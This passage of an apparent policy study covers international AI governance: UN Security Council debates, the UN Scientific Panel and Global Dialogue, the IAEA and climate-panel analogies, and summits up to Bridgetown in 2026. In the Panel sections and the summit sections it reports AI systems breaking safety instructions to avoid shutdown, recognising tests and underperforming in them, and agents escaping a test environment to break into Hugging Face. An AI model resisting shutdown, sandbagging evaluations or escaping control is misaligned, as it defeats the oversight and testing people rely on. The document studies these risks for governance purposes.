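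The Center thinks a new agenda item or a dedicated committee is unlikely because the permanent members do not agree enough. Members could add an agenda item by a procedural vote, but any permanent member could still veto substantive decisions under it, so the Center's pessimism seems justified.

It therefore recommends changes to existing practice. Members could hold regular briefings, include AI in their analysis of particular conflicts and ask the experts who monitor sanctions to look for violations involving AI. The UN could also use AI more to prevent conflicts and run peace operations, which the Center expects to be less controversial than regulating military AI. Some of this has already begun. Switzerland has helped build an AI tool for searching the records of Council meetings, and by the end of 2024 Britain was writing a paper for the UN on AI in peacekeeping. In July 2026 Guterres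 made closing the technology gap a priority in his review of peace operations.

Treating AI as a tool could well benefit peacekeepers, but Council members might then spend their limited time on its uses and neglect its dangers. Such desecuritisation would suit the permanent members that are building military AI, because it might let them avoid dealing with the dangers at all.

### Whether debate builds norms

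The Center also argues that the Council's debates matter even when they produce no text. Customary international law binds states without a treaty and has two elements, a general practice among states and their belief that the law requires it (*opinio juris*). The Center says states contribute to both when they repeat ideas such as "meaningful human control" in the Council and the General Assembly. It expects some positions to become harder to defend over time and says the repeated ideas may become part of a treaty.

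Some evidence supports this argument. In December 2024 the United States and China both told the Council that humans must control the decision to use nuclear weapons, as their presidents had agreed a month earlier. Either government would find it more awkward to abandon a promise it had repeated there. Even Russia, which doubts that the Council should discuss AI at all, now speaks of human control. But it is difficult to say how much the Council contributed, because the same phrases would have spread without any Council meetings as interest in AI grew. In September 2026, 128 of 194 speakers in the General Assembly's annual debate mentioned AI, compared with five delegations four years earlier.

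The legal part of the claim is weaker. A government's request for a new rule on autonomous weapons suggests that it does not think the law already contains one. In 1996 the International Court of Justice declined to find a customary ban on nuclear weapons, although the General Assembly had repeatedly condemned their use. The judges pointed to the substantial numbers of states that had voted against those resolutions or abstained, and to the nuclear powers' continued reliance on deterrence. In 1969 the court had said that a new custom needs support in the practice of the states it specially affects. For military AI these include the United States, China and Russia. A state that persistently objects while a custom is forming can also avoid being bound by it, and American and Russian votes against the resolutions on autonomous weapons could be evidence of such an objection.

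There is also little sign that debate has made unpopular positions harder to hold. The United States abandoned Blinken's position within nine months and continued to block or reject texts on AI in other forums. Guterres told the Council in December 2024 that its members must not let competition over new technologies destabilise international peace, and he repeated this in almost the same words in November 2026. Three days before the second speech, diplomats in Geneva had deleted the word "negotiate" from the mandate on autonomous weapons.

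## The UN Scientific Panel and Global Dialogue on AI

The General Assembly moved faster than the Security Council on civilian AI. It adopted its first resolution on AI in general, without a vote, on 21 March 2024, when the Council had held only one formal meeting on the subject. The United States drafted the resolution, and its ambassador at the time, Linda Thomas-Greenfield, said the members had chosen to "govern artificial intelligence rather than let it govern us". More than 120 states, including China, co-sponsored the resolution.

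The resolution covers "safe, secure and trustworthy" AI for sustainable development, and only in the non-military domain. The Assembly encouraged states to help developing countries gain access to AI, and called on them not to use AI systems that cannot comply with human-rights law. "Secure" here means able to withstand attack or misuse, and does not refer to peace between states. Just over three months later, the United States in turn co-sponsored China's resolution on AI training and infrastructure for developing countries. The two rivals could support each other's resolutions because neither text created a duty or dealt with military power.

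In September 2024 the Assembly adopted the Global Digital Compact, an annex to the Pact for the Future that sets out common aims for digital technology. States promised in the Compact to create a scientific panel on AI and to start a global dialogue on governing it. An advisory body that Secretary-General António Guterres had appointed in 2023 proposed the panel, as Minkara explains for the UN's information centre in Washington. Russia and six other states tried at the last minute to amend the Pact to say that the UN must not intervene in matters within a state's domestic jurisdiction. The Assembly decided by 143 votes to seven, with 15 abstentions, not to consider the amendment.

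### How states set up the two bodies

States spent much of the following year negotiating the details. Tony Oweke, who represented a bloc of 134 developing countries, describes the talks in the Council on Foreign Relations' *The UN's AI Panel Could Shape Global Governance*. His bloc wanted governments to give the Panel some administrative guidance and to have a larger part in nominating its members. Richer countries strongly opposed anything that might let governments influence the Panel's findings. Nearly everyone wanted to keep the Panel independent of technology companies, though four of its 40 members work mainly for large American ones. Governments also distrusted UN agencies, which compete for mandates and donations, and wanted to limit them to practical support.

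The UN General Assembly adopted resolution 79/325 without a vote on 26 August 2025, creating the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI and the Global Dialogue on AI Governance (UN General Assembly, *Terms of reference and modalities for the establishment and functioning*, 2025). The United Nations' *General Assembly Takes Action on Drafts on Security Council Equitable Representation* gave their purpose as "to promote sustainable development and bridge digital divides", with no mention of security.

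The Panel reviews existing research rather than doing its own. Each year it must write a summary report that is "policy-relevant but non-prescriptive", and it may add short thematic briefs. It also updates the Assembly up to twice a year, according to CADE's *UNGA adopts terms of reference for AI Scientific Panel and Global Dialogue*. Members serve for three years in a personal capacity, and no more than two may share a nationality. The Dialogue, which has no power to adopt rules, brings governments together once a year with companies, researchers and campaign groups to compare approaches.

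More than 2,600 people applied to join the Panel. Three UN bodies reviewed the applications, Guterres proposed 40 names, and the Assembly had to accept or reject them. The list included two experts each from the United States, China and Germany, and one each from Russia, Iran and Israel. The United States asked for a recorded vote, according to Digital Watch's *UN General Assembly appoints experts to the Independent International Scientific Panel*. In February 2026 the Assembly appointed the 40 by 117 votes to two. The United States and Paraguay voted against, and Tunisia and Ukraine abstained. Uruguay, speaking for the Group of 77 and China, regretted that anyone had called a vote on such a matter, according to the United Nations.

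The American delegate, whose speech the Inquirer quotes, objected to the "nontransparent way" in which the UN had chosen the members. She also said her government would "not cede authority over AI to international bodies" that authoritarian regimes might influence. The Panel cannot even make recommendations, let alone take authority over AI, so this second objection makes more sense as a warning about what might follow a shared scientific assessment. The United States had drafted the first resolution less than two years earlier and had let the second pass without a vote. Its position on civilian AI then changed, much as its positions on climate security and autonomous weapons had.

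### The Panel's findings on severe risks

The Panel first met in March 2026 and elected Yoshua Bengio and Maria Ressa as co-chairs. Bengio had already warned the Security Council about losing control of AI, and Ressa is a Filipino journalist and Nobel Peace Prize winner. The Independent International Scientific Panel on AI (2026) published a preliminary report on 1 July, after one three-day meeting in person and more than 60 meetings online.

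The Panel found that nobody has a reliable method for keeping highly autonomous AI systems under human direction. There is no scientific guarantee that AI agents will follow their instructions, and researchers have recorded a growing number of cases in which they did not. In laboratory tests, some systems broke safety instructions to avoid being shut down. Some can also detect when they are being tested and may then hide what they can do, so a good test result may not show that a system is safe. The Panel added that several agents working together can create dangers that do not appear in tests of a single agent.

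Much of this evidence comes from situations that researchers designed to provoke bad behaviour, and it cannot show how often such behaviour occurs in ordinary use. But the break-in at Hugging Face later that month involved many agents coordinating outside their test environments, which closely matched what the Panel had described.

The evidence on misuse is strongest for cyberattacks. In the spring of 2026, AI models found a 27-year-old flaw in OpenBSD, an operating system known for its security, and a 16-year-old flaw in widely used video software. Automated tools had already run the code containing the second flaw five million times. Using such models, the makers of the Firefox browser fixed 423 security bugs in April, compared with 20 to 30 in a typical month of 2025. Defenders found these flaws first, but attackers could use the same ability. The Panel was less certain about biological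 weapons. It reported that AI is steadily lowering the expertise a non-state group would need to develop a dangerous agent, but the size of this risk and the conditions under which it could lead to a pandemic remain poorly understood.

The Panel's central idea is that governments face an "evidence dilemma". They need evidence before they make rules, but if they wait until it is firm, the rules may come too late to help. This is an argument for precaution, which Corry associates with the politics of risk. The co-chairs went further in the press release, where Ressa said the risks "to societies, to security, and to our species" were too high (United Nations, 2026). She thus made humanity the referent object, as did the scientists' statements that Ulloa Ruiz and Bas Graells studied.

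Bengio and Ressa declined to recommend policies because they thought doing so would politicise the evidence. But it is difficult to keep advice out of such a report. The Panel wrote that AI agents are a change "that demands action", and called a UN platform "one promising option" for regular talks between governments, companies and scientists. Governments that oppose a larger UN role are unlikely to read the second statement as a purely scientific finding.

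### The first Dialogue

The Dialogue held its first session in Geneva on 6 and 7 July 2026. Its co-chairs were Egriselda López of El Salvador, who also chairs the Global Mechanism on ICT security, and Rein Tammsaar of Estonia. IT-Online reported that Tammsaar hoped for "AI's San Francisco moment", a reference to the city where states signed the UN Charter. All 193 member states could attend, and 163 sent delegations. CADE's *UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance Co-Chairs’ Summary finally published* reports more than 3,000 participants, including over 60 ministers.

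*A summer of AI summits reveals a widening US-China divide* (Tanner, Kerry and colleagues, 2026) describes the main disagreement, which had appeared in the consultations beforehand. Governments were the only group to put capacity-building first, meaning computing power, skills and institutions for countries that lack them. Most of the other groups put safety first. The Panel reports that 118 countries, mostly in the global South, take no part in the major discussions on governing AI, and that the United States has 75 per cent of the computing power in the world's 500 largest AI supercomputers and China 15 per cent. A government with none of this equipment may well worry more about being left out than about losing control of systems it does not have.

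The large powers used the session to promote their own approaches. The American delegate, an adviser from the White House science office, spoke about adoption and economic growth. The European Union asked for a credible scientific baseline and warned of a race to the bottom. China's ambassador in Geneva, Jia Guide, again defended the UN as the main channel and defined digital sovereignty as every country's right to choose AI products "without being coerced into taking sides", according to Xinhua's *China calls for bridging AI divides at inaugural UN Global Dialogue* (2026). This would allow other countries to buy Chinese models even if the United States objected. In its statement *First Global Dialogue on Artificial Intelligence Governance* (2026), the South Centre, an intergovernmental organisation of developing countries, asked for money and measurable progress to back up existing promises.

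Governments did not negotiate an agreed text. The outcome was a summary for which the two co-chairs alone were responsible. The UN Innovation Network's *UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance* lists the four points on which they saw views converging:

- AI could do much for development if countries weigh its opportunities against its risks and build capacity as well as access.
- Gaps in computing power, data and skills determine which countries benefit, and closing them will take investment and cooperation.
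- Governments and companies must consider human rights, and the protection of children in particular, throughout an AI system's life.
- Nobody can govern AI alone, and the UN is well placed to bring everyone together.

Safe, secure and trustworthy AI was one of the session's four themes, but none of these points concerns loss of control, cyberattacks or biological weapons. CADE's *Civil society read‑out report on inaugural United Nations Global Dialogue* records that campaign groups wanted the summary to include prohibitions on AI that applies lethal force and AI that makes weapons of mass destruction easier to obtain. The co-chairs could claim convergence on development and rights because almost any government can support both in general terms, but they could hardly have claimed it on prohibitions that the main military powers had resisted elsewhere.

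Experts who discussed the session with Tanner and colleagues two weeks later were divided. Several were fairly positive, and more than one saw it as the first real chance for governments of the global South to influence AI governance. Others found it abstract and pointed out that the Assembly had so far provided for only one more session, scheduled for 3 and 4 May 2027 in New York, according to the United Nations' *Global Dialogue on AI Governance*. The Global Mechanism on ICT security, by contrast, is permanent, although governments have shown much less public interest in it.

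### An inspectorate like the nuclear agency

Some of the best-known proposals were for a body much stronger than a panel. In May 2023 Sam Altman, Greg Brockman and Ilya Sutskever, then the leaders of OpenAI, wrote that the most powerful AI would probably need an equivalent of the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA). The new agency would inspect any project above a certain level of capability or computing power, require audits and restrict deployment. Guterres said the following month that he would favour such an agency, but that only member states could create it. His advisory body decided in 2024 that it was too early to create one, though states might need an institution with powers of verification and enforcement if the risks became more serious.

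The IAEA, founded in 1957, helps countries without nuclear weapons use peaceful nuclear technology. In return, the Non-Proliferation Treaty requires them to declare their nuclear material and open their facilities to inspectors. The inspectors check the declarations against their own measurements and leave seals and cameras behind. If the figures do not match and the state cannot explain why, the agency's board can report the state to the Security Council. The board reported Iran in 2006, and the Council imposed sanctions that December. An inspectorate can therefore give the Council evidence from a body that neither side controls, which the Council lacked in the dispute over cyberattacks on Georgia.

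For AI, the closest thing to uranium is the specialised chip. The Panel notes that at several steps of the supply chain one company has at least 80 per cent of the world market, as Nvidia does in chip design and TSMC of Taiwan in the most advanced manufacturing. Inspectors could count chips as they left a handful of factories. In a 2023 paper, the computer scientist Yonadav Shavit worked out how they might then check what the chips were doing:

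1. Each chip would occasionally save a record of the model it was training, in a form its owner could not alter.
2. The developer would give inspectors a full account of the training run.
3. Inspectors would visit a random sample of chips and check that the saved records matched the account.

A sample would be enough because a large training run occupies thousands of chips for weeks, so a developer could not easily hide one.

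This could show how much computing power went into a model, but not whether the model was dangerous. Power stations mostly use uranium enriched to 3 to 5 per cent, and bombs need about 90 per cent, so an inspector with the right instrument can tell the two apart. Nobody has a comparable measurement for AI. Inspectors would have to test the model, and the Panel has found that some models can recognise a test and underperform in it. Developers also increasingly improve a finished model's results by giving it more computing power for each answer, which a record of its training would not show. And once a developer has published a model's weights, inspectors no longer have a single site to inspect.

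A less technical problem is which states would accept inspection. The Non-Proliferation Treaty requires full inspections only of states without nuclear weapons. China, France, Russia, the United Kingdom and the United States decide for themselves which civilian sites to open to inspectors. An AI agency on the same terms would inspect other states but exempt the United States and China, where 90 per cent of large-scale computing power is located. For AI, the leading powers would have to accept inspection first, but the Trump administration has refused far less demanding commitments.

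The nuclear bargain might transfer to AI better than the inspections. Most developing countries want computing power and access to good models, and a country might accept checks on how it uses AI in exchange for both. But the countries and companies that could provide them are the ones whose work most needs checking, and they have no similar reason to accept checks.

Robert Trager and colleagues proposed in 2023 that an international body certify countries rather than companies, much as the UN's aviation agency audits how well each state supervises its airlines. Countries could then refuse to trade in products containing AI from an uncertified state, or to sell chips to that state. Foreign inspectors would not have to enter American laboratories, but the threat of trade restrictions would work only if the largest markets took part.

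Guterres still compares AI with more tightly regulated industries. In his November 2026 speech to the Security Council, he named nuclear energy as a model, alongside aviation and medicine, Xinhua reported. He wanted the global framework he had asked for within a year to include independent oversight of AI, but did not say who would provide that oversight.

### A panel like the climate panel

In 2018, France and Canada proposed an international AI panel modelled on the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC). The proposal became a partnership of mostly wealthy countries. In October 2023, Mustafa Suleyman, then head of the AI company Inflection, Eric Schmidt, a former head of Google, and others including Dario Amodei of Anthropic revived the idea. They argued that governments first needed an independent and shared account of what AI could do. Britain's AI safety summit a few weeks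 later led to a separate scientific report. Over 100 experts contributed to its latest edition, *International AI Safety Report 2026*, and 29 countries nominated advisers (Bengio, Clare and Prunkl, 2026). Bengio chairs that report too, and the UN Panel relied on it for several of its findings on risk.

UN member states chose to set up a panel to assess the science of AI and a yearly meeting to discuss it. A panel costs little and does not put any state's secrets at risk. But its design makes it faster and weaker than the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change.

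| | Nuclear agency | Climate panel and conference | AI Panel and Dialogue |
|---|---|---|---|
| Source of evidence | Inspectors' own measurements | Published research | Published research, while companies hold much of the test data |
| What governments do | Accept inspections under a treaty | Approve the panel's summaries and negotiate under a treaty | Appoint the Panel and discuss its report |
| Timing | Continuous | An assessment every six to seven years and a conference every year | A report every year and two sessions so far planned |
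| If a state does not cooperate | The agency can report it to the Security Council | Other states can criticise it | Nothing is provided for |

In the climate panel, governments help define the questions, comment on drafts and approve each summary line by line. This is slow, and Oweke notes that approval has become more difficult as climate politics has become more bitter. But a government that has approved a summary finds it harder to dismiss the science later. The AI Panel reports without anyone's approval, which lets it keep up better with the technology, but no government has to accept its findings. The developing countries that wanted a closer link to governments had a reasonable argument, although such a link could also have let a few governments tone down the findings on risk.

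Evidence about AI is also harder to get than evidence about the climate. Any country can measure the carbon dioxide in the air above it, and thousands of scientists outside the oil industry study the climate. Private companies made 91 per cent of the notable AI models of 2025, and they design most of the safety tests. Government experts mainly see the results developers choose to share, and the Panel has no right to demand more. The Panel proposes independent assessment of AI, like that of medicines and aircraft, which would be closer to the work of an inspectorate.

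Climate diplomats could also negotiate over a number, degrees of warming. The Panel has no such number, because AI models soon score so highly on any standard test that it no longer distinguishes the best from the rest. The Dialogue has no treaty, so it only slightly resembles the yearly climate conference, which serves a treaty under which states report emissions and promise money. Even with a treaty and a respected panel to establish what is happening, efforts to get states to act on climate change have had limited success. Carbon dioxide emissions from fossil fuels are more than 50 percent higher than in 1992, when governments signed the climate convention.

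### The exclusion of military AI

Negotiators made the exclusion of military AI stricter while drafting UN General Assembly resolution 79/325. A draft from June 2025 only described the Global Digital Compact's commitments as non-military. Under the next draft, dated 24 June, the Assembly would declare that the resolution "does not touch" the development or use of AI for military purposes. By 17 July the exclusion also covered the activities of the Panel and the Dialogue, and it remained in the final version.

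The Panel has strictly interpreted its mandate, which excludes the military domain. Its report does not cover autonomous weapons or any other military use of AI. The Panel also treats the malicious use of chemical and biological technology as outside its mandate where it concerns the military domain. It can therefore study whether AI would help a terrorist make a pathogen, but probably not whether AI would help a government's weapons programme do the same, although a government would have far more money and better laboratories.

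The main argument for excluding military AI is that states were not prepared to accept its inclusion. The Assembly adopted both the March 2024 resolution and resolution 79/325 without a vote, but Russia and North Korea voted against its resolution on military AI, adopted between the two. The Panel has Russian, Chinese, American, Iranian and Israeli members working on one report. It is hard to imagine them doing so if the report covered targeting in Ukraine or Gaza. The Panel also depends on published research, and armies publish little about their AI. Russia would also have objected to another body competing with the expert group on autonomous weapons in Geneva.

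Developing countries benefited from the exclusion in a slightly different way. Most of them voted for the military AI resolution, so they are willing to discuss the subject, but the exclusion gave them a forum where weapons would not draw attention away from computing power and skills. It may also have made it harder for others to use security as a reason to deny them technology, which is China's complaint about American export controls.

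Critics can point out that the line between civilian and military AI does not match how companies make and sell it. In July 2025 the Pentagon awarded contracts worth up to $200 million each to Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI, whose models millions of civilians also use. In June 2026 President Trump ordered his government to end contracts with AI companies that repeatedly limit how it uses their products, according to Tanner and colleagues. A model that deceives its testers in a civilian laboratory may also do so in a military headquarters, where the consequences could be worse. Guterres ignored the line when he opened the Dialogue by again calling for controls on autonomous weapons. In November he told the Security Council that the line between civilian and military technology was blurring.

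The UN General Assembly's resolution *Artificial intelligence in the military domain and its implications* likewise "does not cover artificial intelligence in the civilian domain". The Panel may not advise the officials who discuss military AI in Geneva, and they have no panel of their own. Neither process clearly covers a general-purpose model that an army adapts for its own use. The IAEA's main task is to make sure that civilian nuclear material does not end up in weapons. For AI, states have separated civilian from military use on paper but have not given any UN body the task of checking what moves from one to the other.

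Excluding military AI probably did help to create the two bodies, but the Trump administration still voted against the Panel's members. The exclusion also leaves out less than critics fear. The Panel's findings on deception, loss of control and software flaws describe the models themselves, so defence ministries and UNIDIR, which does study military AI, can apply them without a change of mandate. The larger gap concerns how AI is used: how officers rely on a model's advice, what happens when two armies' systems react to each other, and whether a state is using AI to develop biological weapons. States could reconsider the exclusion when they review the Global Digital Compact in May 2027, but they would need the agreement of governments that accepted the Panel partly because it would not cover their armed forces.

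## AI summits outside the UN, from Bletchley Park to Bridgetown

All 193 UN member states had a say in creating the scientific panel and the Global Dialogue. Some governments took a quicker route by holding their own AI summits. Since November 2023, Britain, South Korea, France and India have each hosted one, attended by political leaders and the heads of frontier AI companies. The series has no founding treaty, secretariat or fixed membership. The host chooses the theme, sends the invitations and leads the drafting, which gives it far more influence than a Security Council member gets from a month as president.

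| Summit | How the main text described the danger | Who endorsed it | What they agreed to do |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bletchley Park, November 2023 | "Serious, even catastrophic, harm" | 28 countries and the European Union, including China and the United States | Study the risks together and keep meeting |
| Seoul, May 2024 | Severe risks, such as help with biological weapons or evasion of human oversight | 27 countries and the European Union, but not China | Work out when a model's risks become severe |
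| Paris, February 2025 | Safety as one item in a list of desirable qualities | About 60 countries, including China and India, but not Britain or the United States | Widen access to AI and limit its energy use |
| New Delhi, February 2026 | Security as a basis for trust and economic benefit | 86 countries and two international organisations, including China and the United States | Share tools and knowledge voluntarily |

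### From catastrophic harm to investment

Britain held the first summit at Bletchley Park and limited it to frontier AI, which left out most complaints about AI already in use. Trade unions and campaign groups objected that the prime minister, Rishi Sunak, had shut out the workers and communities that AI affected most. But the narrow theme produced the strongest threat language of the series, in a declaration that both China and the United States signed. In the text, which Digital Watch reproduces, governments gave the developers of unusually powerful AI a "particularly strong responsibility" for its safety but only encouraged them to be open about their plans. Both countries could accept the alarming language more easily because the declaration required little of them.

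The summit also produced more practical results than the declaration. Britain and the United States each announced an AI safety institute, a government body to test advanced models. The participants also commissioned the scientific report that Yoshua Bengio still chairs.

South Korea and Britain hosted the second summit together and added innovation and inclusion to the theme. Its most concrete result was a promise by 16 companies, including the Chinese firm Zhipu AI, to define the level of risk they would consider intolerable, and not to develop or deploy a model if they could not keep its risk below that level. They were to publish their policies by the next summit. By March 2025, 20 companies had made the promise, and METR, an American non-profit that tests AI models, counted 12 with such policies. But each company set its own limit, and no government could penalise a company for ignoring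 it.

France called the third meeting the AI Action Summit, with India as co-chair. President Emmanuel Macron used it to announce €109 billion of private investment in French AI, and the final statement dealt mainly with access, jobs, competition and the environment. Two governments, the United States and Britain, refused to sign the statement, for nearly opposite reasons. Vice-President JD Vance told the summit that he had come to talk about AI's opportunities rather than its safety, and he warned against heavy regulation. Britain complained that the statement did not address national security enough and lacked practical detail on global governance.

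Many researchers shared part of the British complaint. A campaign petition, *AI Summits Need to Take Safety Seriously Again*, quotes the physicist Max Tegmark, who said "it almost felt like they were trying to undo Bletchley" and called the omission of safety "a recipe for disaster". The governments did include the word "safe" in the statement, in a list with "open", "inclusive" and "ethical", but they no longer described what might go wrong. Improve the News, which summarises opposing views of news stories, recorded a similar criticism, that the draft ignored key issues from the earlier summits.

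India, the first host from the global South, chose "impact" as the theme of the 2026 summit and concentrated on access to AI for farmers, schools and clinics. The United States, which had refused the Paris text, endorsed the Indian one, although its delegate, Michael Kratsios, told the summit that it rejected global governance of AI. The companies made more modest promises than in Seoul, agreeing to publish anonymised data on how people use AI and to test their models in more languages.

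The petition describes the change in the summits' names, from "safety" to "action" to "impact", as a grim trend. The hosts' choices clearly mattered, since each text closely follows the interests of the government that led the drafting. But Donald Trump had also returned to office three weeks before the Paris summit, and investment in AI was growing very quickly. A British host in 2025 would probably have produced a text with more about security, but would still have needed the United States to sign it.

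### From AI safety to AI security in Britain

Three days after the Paris summit ended, Britain renamed its AI Safety Institute the AI Security Institute. Peter Kyle, the technology secretary, announced the change at the Munich Security Conference, an annual meeting of political and military leaders. He said the institute would focus on serious risks with security implications, including the use of AI to develop chemical and biological weapons, carry out cyberattacks, commit fraud and produce images of child sexual abuse. It would not focus on bias or freedom of speech. It would set up a team with the interior ministry to work on criminal misuse of AI.

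Kyle presented the new name as the logical next step and said the institute's work would not change. Ian Hogarth, the institute's chair, said it had focused on security from the start. A narrow remit also suits a small organisation whose main advantage is early access to companies' most advanced models. Few other bodies can test whether a model would help someone make a nerve agent.

Michael Birtwistle, associate director of the Ada Lovelace Institute, a British research body that studies the social effects of AI, was deeply concerned that the government had explicitly removed bias from the AI Security Institute's scope. If a faulty algorithm wrongly refuses someone a loan or a welfare payment, that person has been harmed, but no criminal or foreign power has attacked them. Wæver had warned in the 1990s that security thinking encourages people to look for an enemy, and Kyle spoke of protecting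 citizens from those who would turn AI against Britain's institutions and way of life.

Bias therefore lost the most priority under the new name. The loss of human control over AI, which, like bias, need not involve an attacker, was less prominent in the announcement than crime and weapons, but the institute kept working on it. In July 2025 it launched a £15 million research programme on alignment, the problem of making AI systems do what their developers intend. The new name seems to have changed the justification for this work more than the work itself.

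The United States also dropped "safety" from its institute's name, renaming it the Center for AI Standards and Innovation in June 2025. The institutes' international network, founded after the Seoul summit, did the same and became the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science. Unlike the British institute's new name, neither of these contains "security".

### Two appeals after the incidents of 2026

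The incidents of summer 2026 brought frontier risk back to the summits' agenda. On 21 September, two days before the Security Council's meeting on frontier AI, Norway and Finland published an appeal signed by 20 countries and the European Commission. The appeal, the President of the Republic of Finland's *A Call for Control of Frontier AI Models* (2026), says that AI systems had recently been "circumventing testing safeguards, exploiting vulnerabilities and gaining unauthorized access to real-world systems". That description closely matches the break-in at Hugging Face, although the appeal does not mention the break-in or OpenAI.

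They wanted companies to accept mandatory testing and independent evaluation before releasing a model, and governments to share reports of serious incidents. They also asked UN member states to explore creating an international institution that could set standards, enable verification and "convene states when capability thresholds are crossed". Such an institution would be stronger than the scientific panel, which has none of these powers.

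The signatories at the launch included Germany, Canada, Australia, Kenya, South Africa, Singapore and Türkiye, but not China or the United States. By 20 November, 32 states had signed, according to Global Issues' *Bridgetown AI summit to tackle safety as risks outpace capacity to respond* (2026).

France followed with its own text, the Paris Call for AI Safety and Security, on 9 November. About 50 people joined Macron's meeting in person or by video, including Sam Altman of OpenAI, Dario Amodei of Anthropic and the American treasury secretary, Scott Bessent. Macron said AI posed "real risks to our collective security" (Stanciuc, 2026, *AI firms sign Macron's Paris Call*). Twenty-one months earlier he had hosted the summit that critics accused of undoing Bletchley, and its theme was nearly the opposite. The change is good evidence that events can set an agenda as much as the host's preferences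 do.

The number of signatories rose over the following two weeks. Stanciuc counted six countries and ten companies. The Dutch government's *Paris Declaration on AI safety and security* (2026), published the next day, lists nine countries (Bahrain, Britain, Canada, Finland, France, Japan, the Netherlands, Norway and Sierra Leone) and nine companies, including Anthropic, Microsoft, Mistral AI and OpenAI. By 23 November Macron was speaking of 18 national leaders and 11 AI leaders. The United States did not sign, although Bessent attended, and neither did China, Google or Meta.

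The signatories made three main commitments:

- They would build a common framework for evaluating frontier models, and publish results that are not sensitive in a standard format so that others can compare them.
- Developers would disclose their models' abilities and known risks, and be able to shut down models they control, including during training and internal use. Governments recognised the need for laws that make clear who is responsible for large-scale damage, even when the harm crosses a border.
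- Governments and companies would share warnings about serious incidents, and governments would offer whistleblowers a confidential channel.

The promise about internal use is the most relevant to the events of July, because OpenAI's agents escaped during a test, not from a product on sale. The declaration also covers loss of control, which the 2025 Paris statement did not describe. But developers will support outside evaluation only "where appropriate and proportionate to the risk", and the signatories agreed only to explore whether a mechanism for cooperating on incidents would help. The French AI safety group CeSIA said the declaration lacked teeth. The signatories did not agree on a common limit beyond which a company must stop, so on this point the declaration is weaker than the companies' own promises in Seoul.

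The Élysée's *Paris Call for AI safety and security* (2026) lists the Security Council meeting of 23 September among the work its signatories wanted to build on. A Council meeting can therefore add authority to a text that governments sign elsewhere, even when the meeting itself produces no agreed text.

### The Bridgetown summit and a framework within a year

The UN and Barbados co-hosted the Special Summit on AI Safety in Bridgetown on 23 November 2026. It was not part of the regular summit series, which is due to continue in Switzerland in 2027. The meeting took place outside the UN's formal bodies, with no negotiated text and no vote. The organisers excluded military AI. Xinhua reported more than 250 participants from governments, companies, safety institutes, universities and campaign groups. The United States planned to send a senior diplomat, and the organisers expected Chinese experts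 to attend.

Secretary-General António Guterres asked member states to develop a shared framework for managing AI risks within a year. It should be "globally inclusive and principles-based" and have independent, credible oversight, according to The Express Tribune's *UN chief calls for AI risk management framework within a year* (2026). allAfrica's *UN Chief Urges Talks On Global Ai Safety Framework* (2026) gives the elements he wanted it to include:

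- shared safety measures
- common approaches to testing
- clear safeguards and standards
- basic requirements for transparency
- independent evaluation and oversight of advanced models
- support so that every country can apply the framework

His technology envoy, Amandeep Singh Gill, had described the proposal three days earlier as "not a treaty" and "not regulation". He said countries could use the framework to build their own systems for AI safety. This makes the one-year deadline more realistic, but it also makes it less clear where the independent oversight would get its authority, since an inspector who needs a company's permission can do little if the company refuses.

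Guterres cited recent incidents only in general terms. He said outages and cyberattacks had exposed the weaknesses of the digital systems the world depends on, and that AI systems were behaving in ways "even their developers did not always anticipate". He also wanted countries to be more open about serious incidents and near misses so that they could learn from one another, according to Xinhua's *Guterres calls for multilateral framework to manage AI risks worldwide* (2026). The Norwegian and Finnish appeal, which mentions evaded safeguards and unauthorised access, is more specific evidence that the year's incidents moved governments to act.

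He called AI the cause of "the biggest transfer of power in the history of humankind", from states to a few companies and individuals, and said humanity had to keep control of its world. In Buzan and Wæver's terms, this is a securitising move with humanity as the referent object. His proposal was milder. He asked for an "AI Risk Management Framework", a name that fits Corry's politics of risk.

When asked, Barbados's prime minister, Mia Mottley, agreed that an AI company should pay if its agent hacked a Barbadian bank, and that her government should have a "kill switch" to cut off the company's models in an emergency. She argued that a buyer must be able to say "that's it. No more" as a condition of the sale. She added that small states often get no say in rules that apply to them.

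The summit also issued the Bridgetown Call to Action on AI Safety for Humanity. Its main reported request is that governments, companies, financial institutions and foundations invest more in AI capacity in the global South. Participants also suggested shared regional pools of the specialised chips that run AI, and asked for support for an international initiative to keep frontier models under human control. Like India before it, the host was from the global South and gave access to AI a prominent place, even though the summit was about safety.

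This emphasis has a safety argument behind it. The UN's scientific panel found, in a brief published on the eve of the summit, that AI models perform worse in many African languages and Caribbean creoles and can also be less safe in them. A model that has passed its tests in English may therefore still fail in Barbados. Gill cited a World Bank report that counted 500 computer security incident response teams in high-income countries and six in low-income ones. Guterres has proposed a global fund to help close such gaps and estimated in New Delhi that it would need $3 billion.

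Governments' first responses were friendly, but most came from governments that already agreed. Finland's minister, Lulu Ranne, said the summit had heeded the Norwegian and Finnish appeal, according to Telecompaper's *UN Special Summit on AI Safety*. In a video message, Macron went further than his own declaration, arguing that companies should have to accept the Paris Call's principles before selling in a market.

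Guterres's term ends in December 2026, so he will not be in office to pursue the framework. States had not chosen his successor when he made the request, but he said he would advise whoever it was that proper control of AI was essential. In 2023 he also gave states a deadline for a treaty on autonomous weapons, and they missed it while he was still in office.

### A Chinese organisation and an American code

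On 16 July 2026, 29 countries signed an agreement in Shanghai to create the World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization (WAICO), a permanent body that China had proposed a year earlier in place of occasional summits. *World AI Cooperation Organization founded in Shanghai* (Stan, 2026) lists Russia, Belarus, Serbia, Cuba, Brazil and Venezuela among the founders, along with 10 African and 12 Asian countries. Xinhua reported that by 9 November WAICO had 38 founding members and China had become the first to ratify the agreement.

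WAICO will be an independent intergovernmental organisation headquartered in Shanghai. Its members aim to make AI "beneficial, safe and fair", according to Xinhua's *29 countries sign agreement on establishing World AI Cooperation Organization* (2026). China's foreign ministry says the work will focus on practical cooperation and training for the global South, and President Xi Jinping promised 5,000 training places for developing countries over five years. The published aims do not include inspecting models or setting limits on them. WAICO's main focus is development, whereas the Paris Call is mainly about safety.

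The new organisation fits awkwardly with China's claim that the UN should be the main channel for governing AI. China Economic Review's *China establishes AI governing body with 29 founding nations* (2026) describes it as an attempt to shape governance outside the UN system. China can answer that the agreement upholds the purposes of the UN Charter and that Guterres attended the signing. He called WAICO a "natural development" of an earlier Chinese initiative and said "every nation needs a seat at the table", according to Xinhua's *Mankind creates first global intergovernmental AI cooperation organization* (2026). But a host country usually has considerable influence over a new organisation's staff and priorities, and the United States is unlikely to accept guidance from a body based in Shanghai.

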